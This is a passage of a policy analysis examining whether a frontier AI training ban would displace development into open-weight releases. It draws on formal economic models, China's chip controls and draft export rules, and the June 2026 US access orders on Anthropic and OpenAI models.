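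In AI, the main complements are chips, cloud computing and advertising. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and rents computers to companies that use the models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says free models increase demand for computing. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and that its AI-related revenue at least doubled. They credit much of this to developers who build on Qwen, though these customers might have rented computers from Alibaba anyway to run another model. Meta earns its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2023 that he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect its Llama models to bring in much revenue soon.

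Tsai contrasts companies like his own with "pure-play model developers", who struggle to make money from open models. A barred firm that sells only access to its models would be in that position. It could add a complementary business, such as hosting, but would then compete with cloud companies that already have one.

A firm can also publish a model to hurt a competitor. The free model only needs to be good enough for most commercial uses. Customers then refuse to pay high prices for the leader's model, and the leader has less money to train the next one. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, says that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". He compares the result to a study group, in which each company builds on what the others have published.

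A training ban would weaken the first half of this motive. Governments could keep paying for the joint project even if free models cut into its sales, and a barred firm could not legally take the lead however many sales the project lost. But sharing could become more useful, because firms under a compute limit would depend on better methods, which they would find faster by learning from one another.

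Open release also attracts people. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers at Chinese developers see it as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that contributing to open source earns his company respect. If a barred firm is losing staff to the joint project, a well-known open model might help it recruit and perhaps raise money. An open model can also bring in business customers. Yang gave the example of a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of Moonshot's K2. By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen.

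None of these gains depends on whether the release is safe. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) expresses the developer's payoff as profit minus χ times the harm from the release, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. If χ is close to zero, the developer may publish a model whose total harm far exceeds the developer's profit. Commey notes that the same problem can make firms too closed, since a firm that profits from restricting access ignores the benefits an open model would bring others.

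### Kimi K3 and other companies' hardware

A firm that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants its model has another reason to publish its weights. Moonshot was short of chips in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, less than two weeks after it announced the model.

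Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing K3's weights in effect makes large hosting companies such as Databricks, and the hardware they already own, part of Moonshot's distribution system. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access, and K3 can spread to users Moonshot could never have served. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips, so hosting companies are much more likely than individuals to run it.

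A company short of chips loses less money by publishing its weights. Suppose three million users want its model, but it can serve only one million. It loses nothing if other hosts serve the two million it would have turned away. It loses money only if some of its own million leave for a cheaper host or stay but demand a lower price. A company with spare chips has much more to lose because it could have served all three million itself.

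This does not show that the shortage caused the release. Moonshot had published K2 the year before, so it was already releasing models this way. Chan himself says that American export controls on advanced chips do not fully explain why Chinese developers publish weights, though limited computing power makes the strategy more attractive.

Kotasthane and colleagues go further and call the shortage explanation a myth. They point to reports of unused computing capacity at Chinese cloud companies. They also argue that if shortages were the main cause, the companies with the fewest chips would publish the most. But Alibaba has the largest stock of AI chips in China and publishes more than anyone, while smaller start-ups often tried to sell closed access first. Meta had one of the world's largest clusters and faced no export controls when it published Llama.

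These examples show that a company can have good reasons to publish without any shortage, but a shortage may still make a difference to a company that has one, as Moonshot clearly did. The unused capacity in China is also weaker evidence than it seems, because idle chips at one company help another only if it can rent them on good terms and link enough of them to run a very large model.

A training ban might even relieve a large barred firm's shortage of chips. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips could finish the largest legal training run in a day or two and then go back to serving customers, so the firm would have less need of other companies' hardware. But a start-up with a popular model and few chips would be in Moonshot's position, and so would a larger firm that could not buy new chips because the joint project had first claim on them.

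### What the formal models predict

Several economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of the choice between open and closed release. None of the models includes a training ban, but each isolates a factor that a ban would change.

Habibi began with data on 86 language models and their scores on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge. For every ten points of lead over the best open model of its day, a model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were less likely than others to publish their weights, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. The link between a model's lead and its openness is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way if companies that plan to publish spend less on training.

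To explain the pattern, Habibi modelled a company that owns some of the applications in which its AI model is useful. If the company publishes the model, it loses the fees it could charge everyone else, but outsiders improve the model, which benefits the company's own applications. The company publishes only while its lead over the best open model is below a threshold. Companies that own a medium share of the applications publish most readily, because those with few applications need the fees and those with nearly all of them gain little from outsiders' help.

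The idea that outsiders improve a published model is the weakest part of this theory. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of about 4,800 other programmers, before and after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the other group, depending on the method. But the field was busy at the time for many reasons, and more activity does not necessarily give Meta a better model. Yang says that publishing weights helps Moonshot find customers but does not help it improve its base model.

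Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a developer that chooses how open to make a finished model, which a second company then adapts and improves. An open model earns the developer only a reputation, while a closed one earns it a share of the revenue but leaves it to pay for hosting. For a fixed revenue share, their equations imply that full openness beats almost complete closure when

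α₀ < [ε(1 − *c*)/2 + *p*] / (1 + δ − ε − *c*).

Here α₀ is the model's performance before anyone adapts it, ε the reputational reward for openness, δ the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, *c* the cost of hosting and *p* a legal penalty on closed models. If ε and δ are both 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and there is no penalty, the developer prefers full openness to full closure when performance is below 0.25. The units are arbitrary, and partial openness may serve the developer better than either. Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally choose closure as performance rises, and they observe that companies keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones.

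Laws can move this threshold. Qiu and colleagues had in mind rules like the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open models from paperwork and so penalises closed ones. A penalty of 0.1 on closed models raises the threshold in the example from 0.25 to 0.36. If a training ban came with a rule against publishing weights that put the same penalty on open models instead, the threshold would drop to 0.14. By this reasoning, even a modest fine would deter some releases, though it would have the least effect on releases of the weakest models.

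*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a customer who can switch to a rival. A developer sells access to a company that builds an application, and in the next period a rival offers a comparable model at a low price. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt at low cost, so the customer uses it more, but the published tools and documentation also make it easier to switch. The customer also learns the first model's quirks by using it, which makes switching harder. The customer stays if *kQ*₁ is at least as large as η₁, where *k* is the strength of this learning, *Q*₁ is the customer's first-period effort and η₁ is the developer's first-period openness.

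The developer then has three sensible strategies. In "Harvest" it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the customer will leave. In "Defend" it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. In "Dominate" it cuts the fee, which encourages the customer to learn so much about the model that the developer can still be fairly open. The table shows the developer's total profit under each strategy, calculated from the paper's formulas using the values in one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. An openness value of 1.5 means the model is fully open.

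| Strength of learning, *k* | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 (Harvest) |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

In this model, openness falls sharply as soon as the customer becomes worth keeping, then rises again. A barred firm that expects to lose its customers to the joint project next year has no later sales to protect, so Harvest would suit it best. A firm that expects to keep its customers for years would have more reason to restrict openness. However, the model counts documentation and tools as well as weights as part of openness, and it assumes the developer still charges for access when fully open. Alibaba charges for access to Qwen while releasing its weights, but a firm with nothing to sell alongside its weights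 could not do the same.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies a winner-take-all race to develop a technology, in which companies choose how much to publish while still racing. In a Nash equilibrium, no company would gain by changing only its own choice. When each company must be either fully open or fully closed, even deciding whether a non-trivial equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. There may therefore be no simple rule for predicting which companies will publish.

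| Model | Key assumption | What a training ban would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner and Tirole, as Habibi describes them | The firm sells something that benefits from the free product | Leave it intact for chip, cloud and advertising companies; it never held for firms that sell only model access |
| Habibi | Outsiders improve an open model, and the firm can use the improvements | Weaken it if the ban also limits further training of existing models, as the MIRI draft does |
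| Qiu and colleagues | One developer, with a finished model and no competitor | Cap performance, which favours openness, but the model cannot show what happens when a better competitor disappears |
| Xu and colleagues | Rival models are about equally capable | Make it more accurate among barred firms, but break it if the project sells a much better model |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | The winner of the race takes everything | Break it for frontier training; a smaller race to build the best legal model could remain |

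Like Qiu and colleagues, Habibi predicts that a developer will publish more readily once its model is no longer exceptional. Qiu and colleagues measure this by how good the model is in itself, while Habibi measures it by the model's lead over the best open model. A ban that stopped OpenAI from training a successor to its best closed model would not by itself reduce that lead, which would shrink only as open models caught up.

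### Firms that changed course

Meta, Baidu and OpenAI have each changed how they release models, with no training ban in force.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026, it introduced Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. In August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's complement was advertising throughout, so that cannot explain on its own why it closed one model and opened the next. Habibi's theory would explain the closure if Muse Spark was further ahead of the best open model than Llama had been. But a company might also close a model because it hopes to sell access or considers the model dangerous. Meta's record shows that a company can have a large complement, a long history of open release and plenty of chips, and still keep a model closed.

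Baidu moved the other way. Its chief executive had been one of the strongest defenders of closed models in China, but in June 2025 the company published its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this to competitive pressure, after other Chinese developers succeeded with models that anyone could freely use and modify. By then the American chip controls were more than two years old, and Baidu had remained closed for most of that time. Competition from the free models of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore explains the timing better than the restriction does. Of the three cases, this one best supports premise 2, because a company that had sold closed access gave it up for some of its main models once good free ones existed.

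Release terms also loosened during this period. Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies published more capable models, Qwen3 and R1, under licences that allow almost any use.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models under a permissive licence while keeping its flagship models closed. The larger one runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, so both suit customers who want to run a model on their own machines. A company that releases only its weaker models loses few sales of its best one. OpenAI also signed Microsoft's open letter in favour of open weights, but its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

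A barred firm may be most likely to follow OpenAI's approach of publishing a small model and selling access to a large one. This would add an open release without giving up the firm's main source of revenue. But OpenAI had already started doing this in 2025, so such releases would count as displacement only if a ban led the firm to publish more or better models.

### When every barred firm has the same limit

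A training ban would hold many developers at one compute threshold. The effect on prices depends on what else customers can get. In this example, customers value a barred firm's model at 100, the best free model at 70 and the leader's model at 130. The leader charges 40. All prices are on top of the cost of running the model. Customers choose the option with the greatest value minus price.

| What customers can choose from | Most the firm can charge |
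|---|---|
| The leader's model at 40, the firm's model and the free model | 10 |
| The firm's model and the free model, with no leader | 30 |
| Two barred firms' equal models and the free model | Close to 0, if the firms compete on price |
| The firm's model and an equal free model | 0 |

While the leader's model is on sale, a customer who pays 40 for a model worth 130 is left with 90, so the barred firm can charge no more than 10. If the ban takes the leader's model off the market, the firm only has to beat a free model worth 70, and the most it can charge rises from 10 to 30. Its weights are then more valuable, so it has more reason to keep them private. Commey lists other advantages of closed access, including customers' dependence on the provider, data about how they use the model and control over what others build on it.

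The last two rows give the case for displacement. If several firms train to the same limit and reach the same capability, competition drives the price towards zero, and none of them loses much by publishing. A single open release is enough to drive the price towards zero for all of them. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, models a closed company's daily revenue as proportional to *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), where *y* is the cost of training its own model, *x* is the cost of training the best open one, and *f* converts training cost into value for customers. When an open model reaches the common limit, *x* equals *y* and the revenue is zero.

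Without a ban, a closed company can respond to a rival's free model by training a better one, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to charge for access while open models improved. A ban removes that option for any firm already at the limit, which gives it a reason to publish its weights that ordinary competition does not. The first strong open model would most likely come from a company that sells chips or cloud computing, and that company would probably have published anyway. The releases caused by the ban would come from its closed rivals, once they could no longer sell access to their own models.

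However, firms with equal computation can still produce models of different quality. DeepSeek and Meta have trained similarly good models with very different amounts of computation. Under a compute limit, a firm with better methods, better data or more useful products could stay ahead of a free model for some time. Its methods would also be its most valuable secret. If it published its weights, rivals could study them, train them further and use them to generate training data, though the weights would not reveal exactly how the firm trained the model. A firm that depends on being more efficient than its rivals therefore has a new reason to keep its weights private. It might even want governments to restrict open models, because in Habibi's model a company with a large lead earns more when the open alternatives improve slowly.

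The level of the limit determines how soon firms would have similarly capable models. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a firm that has trained with 4×10²⁵ could still respond to a free competitor by training a larger model, if it could get the chips. Under a limit of 10²⁴, nobody could train with 4×10²⁵ again, and the firm's existing model would at first be better than anything a newcomer could build. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, newcomers would need about three years and four months to match it. The firm could charge for access throughout that time unless an equally good model was already public.

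The firm would then have reason to keep its finished model closed while releasing it would add the most to what the public could download. Only after others had caught up would it lose little revenue by giving the model away. Firms that are going bankrupt, or that earn their money elsewhere, might release sooner. The joint project could also prompt an earlier release by selling access to a much better model. That would remove most of what the firm could charge for its older model, even though it would still be more capable than any open one.

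## How developers responded to chip controls and to the 2026 access orders

No government has yet barred companies from frontier training, but the United States has restricted developers in two other ways. Since October 2022 it has limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in June 2026 it limited who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese companies published far more models after the chip controls began, so supporters of the displacement argument are most likely to cite that case. The access orders lasted only weeks, but they affected the kind of company that a training ban would bar.

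### What the chip controls left possible

The first controls covered exports of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support to China. The Commerce Department extended them in October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese developers could still get some good chips, such as the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with an early version of the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

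The controls do not limit the size of a training run, but the chip shortage has worked rather like a fairly high limit. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP by October 2026. This is twenty times the limit suggested for MAGIC and a fiftieth of the limit in the Intelsat-style plan.

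The controls are not the only reason for the shortage. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. It also cites figures showing that the four biggest American technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents put in less than $40 billion between them. With so much less money, the Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than the American ones even without the controls.

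### Chinese and American programmers around four policy events

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect the controls with China's openness. It combines Chinese policy documents, a list of open-model releases, GitHub activity, research preprints with their authors' countries and employers, and the text of American patents. The list shows that Chinese open-model releases increased rapidly after 2022. Alibaba alone published more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

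Open models were spreading in other countries too, so the controls may not have caused any rise after 2022. To test this more closely, Jin and colleagues looked at what programmers did in the weeks around four American decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which supported American chip manufacturing, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

Jin and colleagues measured forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make in their own GitHub accounts, usually to use or modify it. For each event, they compared weekly forks of projects related to language models with the number in the week before the event. Forks from China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or one extra fork a week for every seven projects. Forks from the United States rose by 0.012, or one for every 83 projects. The difference between the two countries was largest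 around the export controls that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls were the cause.

Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models. This should remove the effect of anything that changed how active Chinese programmers were in general.

The weakest part of the design is how it assigns programmers to countries. Jin and colleagues inferred location from the time of day, counting forks made between hour 0 and hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If these hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning on America's east coast. They also make up 18 of the 24 hours, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would appear three times as large in the Chinese figures as in the American ones. Jin and colleagues found a roughly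 twelvefold difference, so the uneven split would not explain all of it, but programmers in Europe and India probably contributed to the result.

The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to isolate. The week before the October 2022 controls included China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were away, so Chinese forks would have risen afterwards even without the controls. Comparing language-model projects with other kinds of software corrects for the holiday, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a strong new model attracts forks with or without new controls. The comparison cannot remove that effect.

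The larger problem for the displacement argument is that forks measure use. A programmer in Shanghai who copies Llama takes something Meta has already published and adds nothing to the supply of open models. The evidence on forks is consistent with the controls making Chinese programmers keener on open models without changing any company's decision to release one. Jin and colleagues also have data on releases, but no comparison group of similar companies that were not subject to the controls. They are careful to describe the connection as an association.

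Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, China's output of research papers grew relative to America's in fields such as compressing models, training them further at low cost and running them on phones. This finding bears more directly on a training ban, because firms under a compute threshold would have good reason to do the same kind of work. However, the study counted papers instead of measuring each field's share, and China's output of AI research was growing quickly overall, so these fields would have grown somewhat anyway.

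They also compared 189 official open models, American and Chinese, with 1,792 versions modified by others. On standard tests, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release of similar size, though their advantage shrank as models got larger. If barred firms published small models under a low compute limit, outsiders might therefore improve them considerably, unless the treaty also limited further training, as the MIRI draft does.

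Jin and colleagues found that Chinese open models spread well beyond China. Researchers in China and the United States, including those at American companies, mentioned the models at broadly similar rates. American patents hardly ever mentioned Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use the Chinese models more than they admit, because lawyers and procurement rules discourage them from naming the models in patents.

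### Other reasons for China's openness

The Chinese government supported open source long before the chip controls. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for "open source and openness" repeats a phrase from the 2017 national AI plan. American policy also favoured open-source AI at the time.

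Beijing's more recent support is harder to separate from the controls. Cheung and Wang call it a deliberate response to the shortage of computing power. They say published models let developers around the world contribute improvements that China lacks the hardware to make alone, and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the models. If Cheung and Wang are right, the controls pushed developers toward open release partly by prompting official encouragement, and a researcher who subtracted that encouragement as a separate cause would underestimate displacement. A barred firm could not count on similar encouragement, because its own government would have signed the treaty that barred it and might well prefer that it published nothing.

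Chinese companies could also build on Llama, which Meta first released in February 2023, four months after the first controls. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively. Mistral publishes many models and was never a target of the controls on China, so it gives some idea of what might have happened without them.

Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, turned to open releases partly in imitation of DeepSeek. It had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn something from API sales and partnerships. Li also said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market at all, since customers there would not trust a Chinese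 company's API. An American firm barred by a treaty wouldn't have this problem with customers at home.

Zhipu and Baidu both changed course under R1's influence, but the chip controls could still have been an indirect cause. DeepSeek's engineers worked under the controls, and R1 impressed people largely because they had succeeded with limited hardware. The controls may also have encouraged DeepSeek to publish, though nobody has shown that they did. Zhipu and Baidu had worked under the same controls for two years without opening their best models, until DeepSeek's fame persuaded them to do so.

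Chips alone also don't explain individual companies' choices well. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept its Doubao models closed throughout. Alibaba has changed its policy repeatedly. It sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API, and Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to publish weights in full while managers cared more about API revenue. It then kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed too. It resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, but asked outside companies hosting the model for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had done. Webster thinks the closure of Qwen 3.6 was most likely a business decision, because Alibaba has a large cloud division that can serve customers itself.

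The chip controls applied to all these companies for the whole period, so the controls alone cannot explain why ByteDance and DeepSeek chose differently or why Alibaba reversed itself. They probably made open release more attractive to companies with few chips of their own. It is not known how many of the releases would have happened without them.

### China considers limits on release

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a pattern in Chinese policy since 2017. The country's leaders relax the rules to help companies grow when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong. The success of R1 had made them confident, though a weak economy still favored looser rules. If the pattern holds, China's openness should become less secure as its models get better.

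By mid-2026, there were signs that China might restrict open releases of its most advanced models. At a roundtable convened by a branch of China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open models, submit advanced ones to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security.

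Observers disagreed about how close Beijing was to settling its policy. In August, Cheung and Wang thought it was converging on a tiered system, though they acknowledged that this was not yet in legislation. Webster, writing four days later, thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against security. He doubted that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thought serious cyberattacks or a biological threat were more likely to prompt one. He also noted that Chinese officials can wait, since leading American models are about six months ahead and any dangerous surprise would probably appear in those models first.

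The Commerce Ministry published a draft on 16 October that would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of any model that meets one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would also exceed the parameter threshold.

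The draft restricts open release less than those thresholds suggest. It would exempt technology already in the public domain, including published weights. The ministry also promised easier procedures for open-source projects, and its spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that these would let a company export once it had registered. The law firm Akin warned in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the ministry had not yet published all the details.

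Companies must already register before exporting any technology on the list, though Akin considers it unsettled which activities count as exporting. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

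Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, introducing his October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thought it showed that Beijing could stop the outflow if it wanted to. The exemptions support Thorbecke's interpretation for now. But officials can later withhold automatic approval, and once companies have to register each release, the government will know about it beforehand.

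The exemption for published technology could also backfire. ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies a reason to rush out models above the thresholds before the rules become final. Phil Zimmermann released PGP when he did for a similar reason. If the drafters of a training ban announced a future rule on weights and exempted whatever was public by then, companies with far more capable models would have the same reason to release them early.

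So far the visible change is toward closed or restricted releases. When the Reuters report appeared in July, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested watching for two signs of government pressure: a closed release from a company that used to publish its best model, and an open model with government-required limits. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had removed some hacking abilities from its new Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

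These changes came soon after the draft, but the draft may not have caused them. Alibaba had closed flagship models before, apparently for commercial reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event that month that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, which would be a reason for caution with or without new rules.

### The American orders of June 2026

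The second case began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to build a framework for vetting new models (Fortune, 2026). The order also bars the government from requiring a licence or clearance before a company releases a model, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The department used an existing power to impose a licence requirement by writing to the exporter. A government official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented, since such letters usually concern specific buyers that may be involved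 with weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

On 25 June, before GPT-5.6 was on sale, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI opened a preview to about twenty companies the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies' participation, but OpenAI's announcement, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), said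 only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

The Commerce Department withdrew its order to Anthropic on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Digital Policy Alert. Axios reported that by 8 July the administration had also lifted the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House official objected to that description, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI had gone along with the request but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, DW reported.

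Neither company responded by publishing weights. Anthropic would have broken the order by doing so, because foreigners could have downloaded them. OpenAI had no such legal obstacle, but it expected to sell GPT-5.6 widely within weeks and would have given up that revenue for nothing. Both companies could also keep training larger models while the restrictions lasted. In this episode, two leading closed developers complained about a short government restriction on their sales, but they complied and waited for it to end.

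Anthropic went further than the order required by cutting off its American customers as well, so a rule against publishing weights would probably work on companies like these. The eighteen-day interruption does not show whether they would publish without such a rule if they had no prospect of returning to the frontier.

Rules that treat open and closed models differently might have more influence on release than either order. In January 2025, the American government issued a framework that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but not to export published weights. A company could have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, so no company had to make that choice.

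Testing closed frontier models while exempting open ones would create a similar incentive only if the tests were burdensome and compulsory. The White House official described testing under the June order as voluntary. A developer that can decline a test doesn't need to give away a valuable model to avoid it.

### The fall in market share on OpenRouter

The June orders made some customers look for alternatives. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable had made open models seem a serious option. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments without their own frontier developers to keep open-weight models available as a hedge, because nobody can switch off a copy on a country's own computers.

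Dawn also reported figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek now led by a clear margin. Dawn published the figures in an article about the orders, but they do not show that the orders caused the change.

The dates make that unlikely. Commerce sent its letter on 12 June, so even if the period ran from 1 January to 30 June, about nine-tenths of it had passed before Anthropic switched anything off. The orders also did not apply to Google, and OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale. Dawn mentions two other reasons for the shift. Closed models had been getting more expensive to use, and around the time of the orders Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. Daily figures would be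 much more informative, because if the orders mattered, the three companies' share should have dropped suddenly in mid-June and partly recovered in July.

A company group's share can also fall while use of its models rises. If the number of requests on OpenRouter doubled over the six months, a group that went from 55 per cent to 33 per cent would have handled 20 per cent more requests than before. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they choose the platform partly for how easily it lets them change models. A bank with a long contract for one company's model wouldn't appear in these figures.

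Even a sudden drop on 12 June would have shown only that demand had been displaced, not that developers had published more in response. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, but by then it had been publishing its models for a year. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania predicted less openness, telling Dawn that if Washington considers models like Mythos too risky, Beijing will not want them open either. The Chinese draft of October at least partly supports that prediction.

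### How close each case comes to a training ban

| | Chip controls on China | June 2026 orders | Training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Legal, but good chips are scarce | Unaffected | Illegal above the limit |
| Sale of the best existing model | Unaffected | Restricted for a few weeks | Legal under most proposals |
| Publication of weights | Unaffected, with Beijing's encouragement | Illegal for Anthropic's two models | Legal for outsiders under most proposals |
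| Position of the companies | Behind the leaders | Leaders | Leaders, unless the project takes them in |
| How long companies expect it to last | Years | Weeks | Years or permanently |

The chip controls most resemble Belfield's plan, which also limits access to chips instead of setting a compute threshold. A company outside the partnership would be in roughly DeepSeek's position, free to train whatever it could with older hardware. The controls are a poorer guide to MAGIC, because under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody outside the project could legally have trained DeepSeek's V3, however efficiently they used their chips.

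Zhipu and Moonshot also had little to lose by opening their models, because few people outside China were paying for the closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would have large revenues from customers who already trust them when a ban began. The Chinese companies could hope that fame and outside help would bring them to the frontier, whereas a barred firm would have no legal way to get there. For both reasons, the Chinese record probably overstates how readily a leading American firm would release its weights, at least while its closed models still sold.

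The June case involved the relevant companies, but it barred Anthropic from selling its models, not from training them. A training ban would do almost the opposite, so the case is useful mainly as evidence that large American developers obey such orders.

A closer match to a ban under Belfield's plan may be developing in China, though with a release rule added. If Beijing adopts the October draft and enforces it strictly, Moonshot and Alibaba will have limited chips and will also need a licence to publish their largest models. Their next few models would then show whether companies in that position keep their best models closed, publish smaller ones that stay under 2 trillion parameters, or do both.

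## How much misuse risk the displaced releases would add

Even if a ban led barred firms to publish more models, attackers would gain only from releases that let them do something they couldn't already do. Premise 3 of the displacement argument is that the best freely available models would become more capable than without the ban. Premise 4 is that this extra capability would raise misuse risk. Both premises depend on what attackers could already download, buy or steal.

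### Comparing a release with what already exists

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that anyone assessing an open model should judge its marginal risk by comparing it with its substitutes. According to Commey, who builds on their work, they traced an open model's benefits and harms to the same two features: users can adapt it, and its developer can barely monitor them.

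The marginal risk of a release depends on what the model can do and on how soon another developer would have published an equally good one. Suppose a barred firm publishes a model that helps with kinds of attack that no earlier open model could help with. The release gives attackers four extra months of that help if another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, and three extra years if nobody else would have done so for three years.

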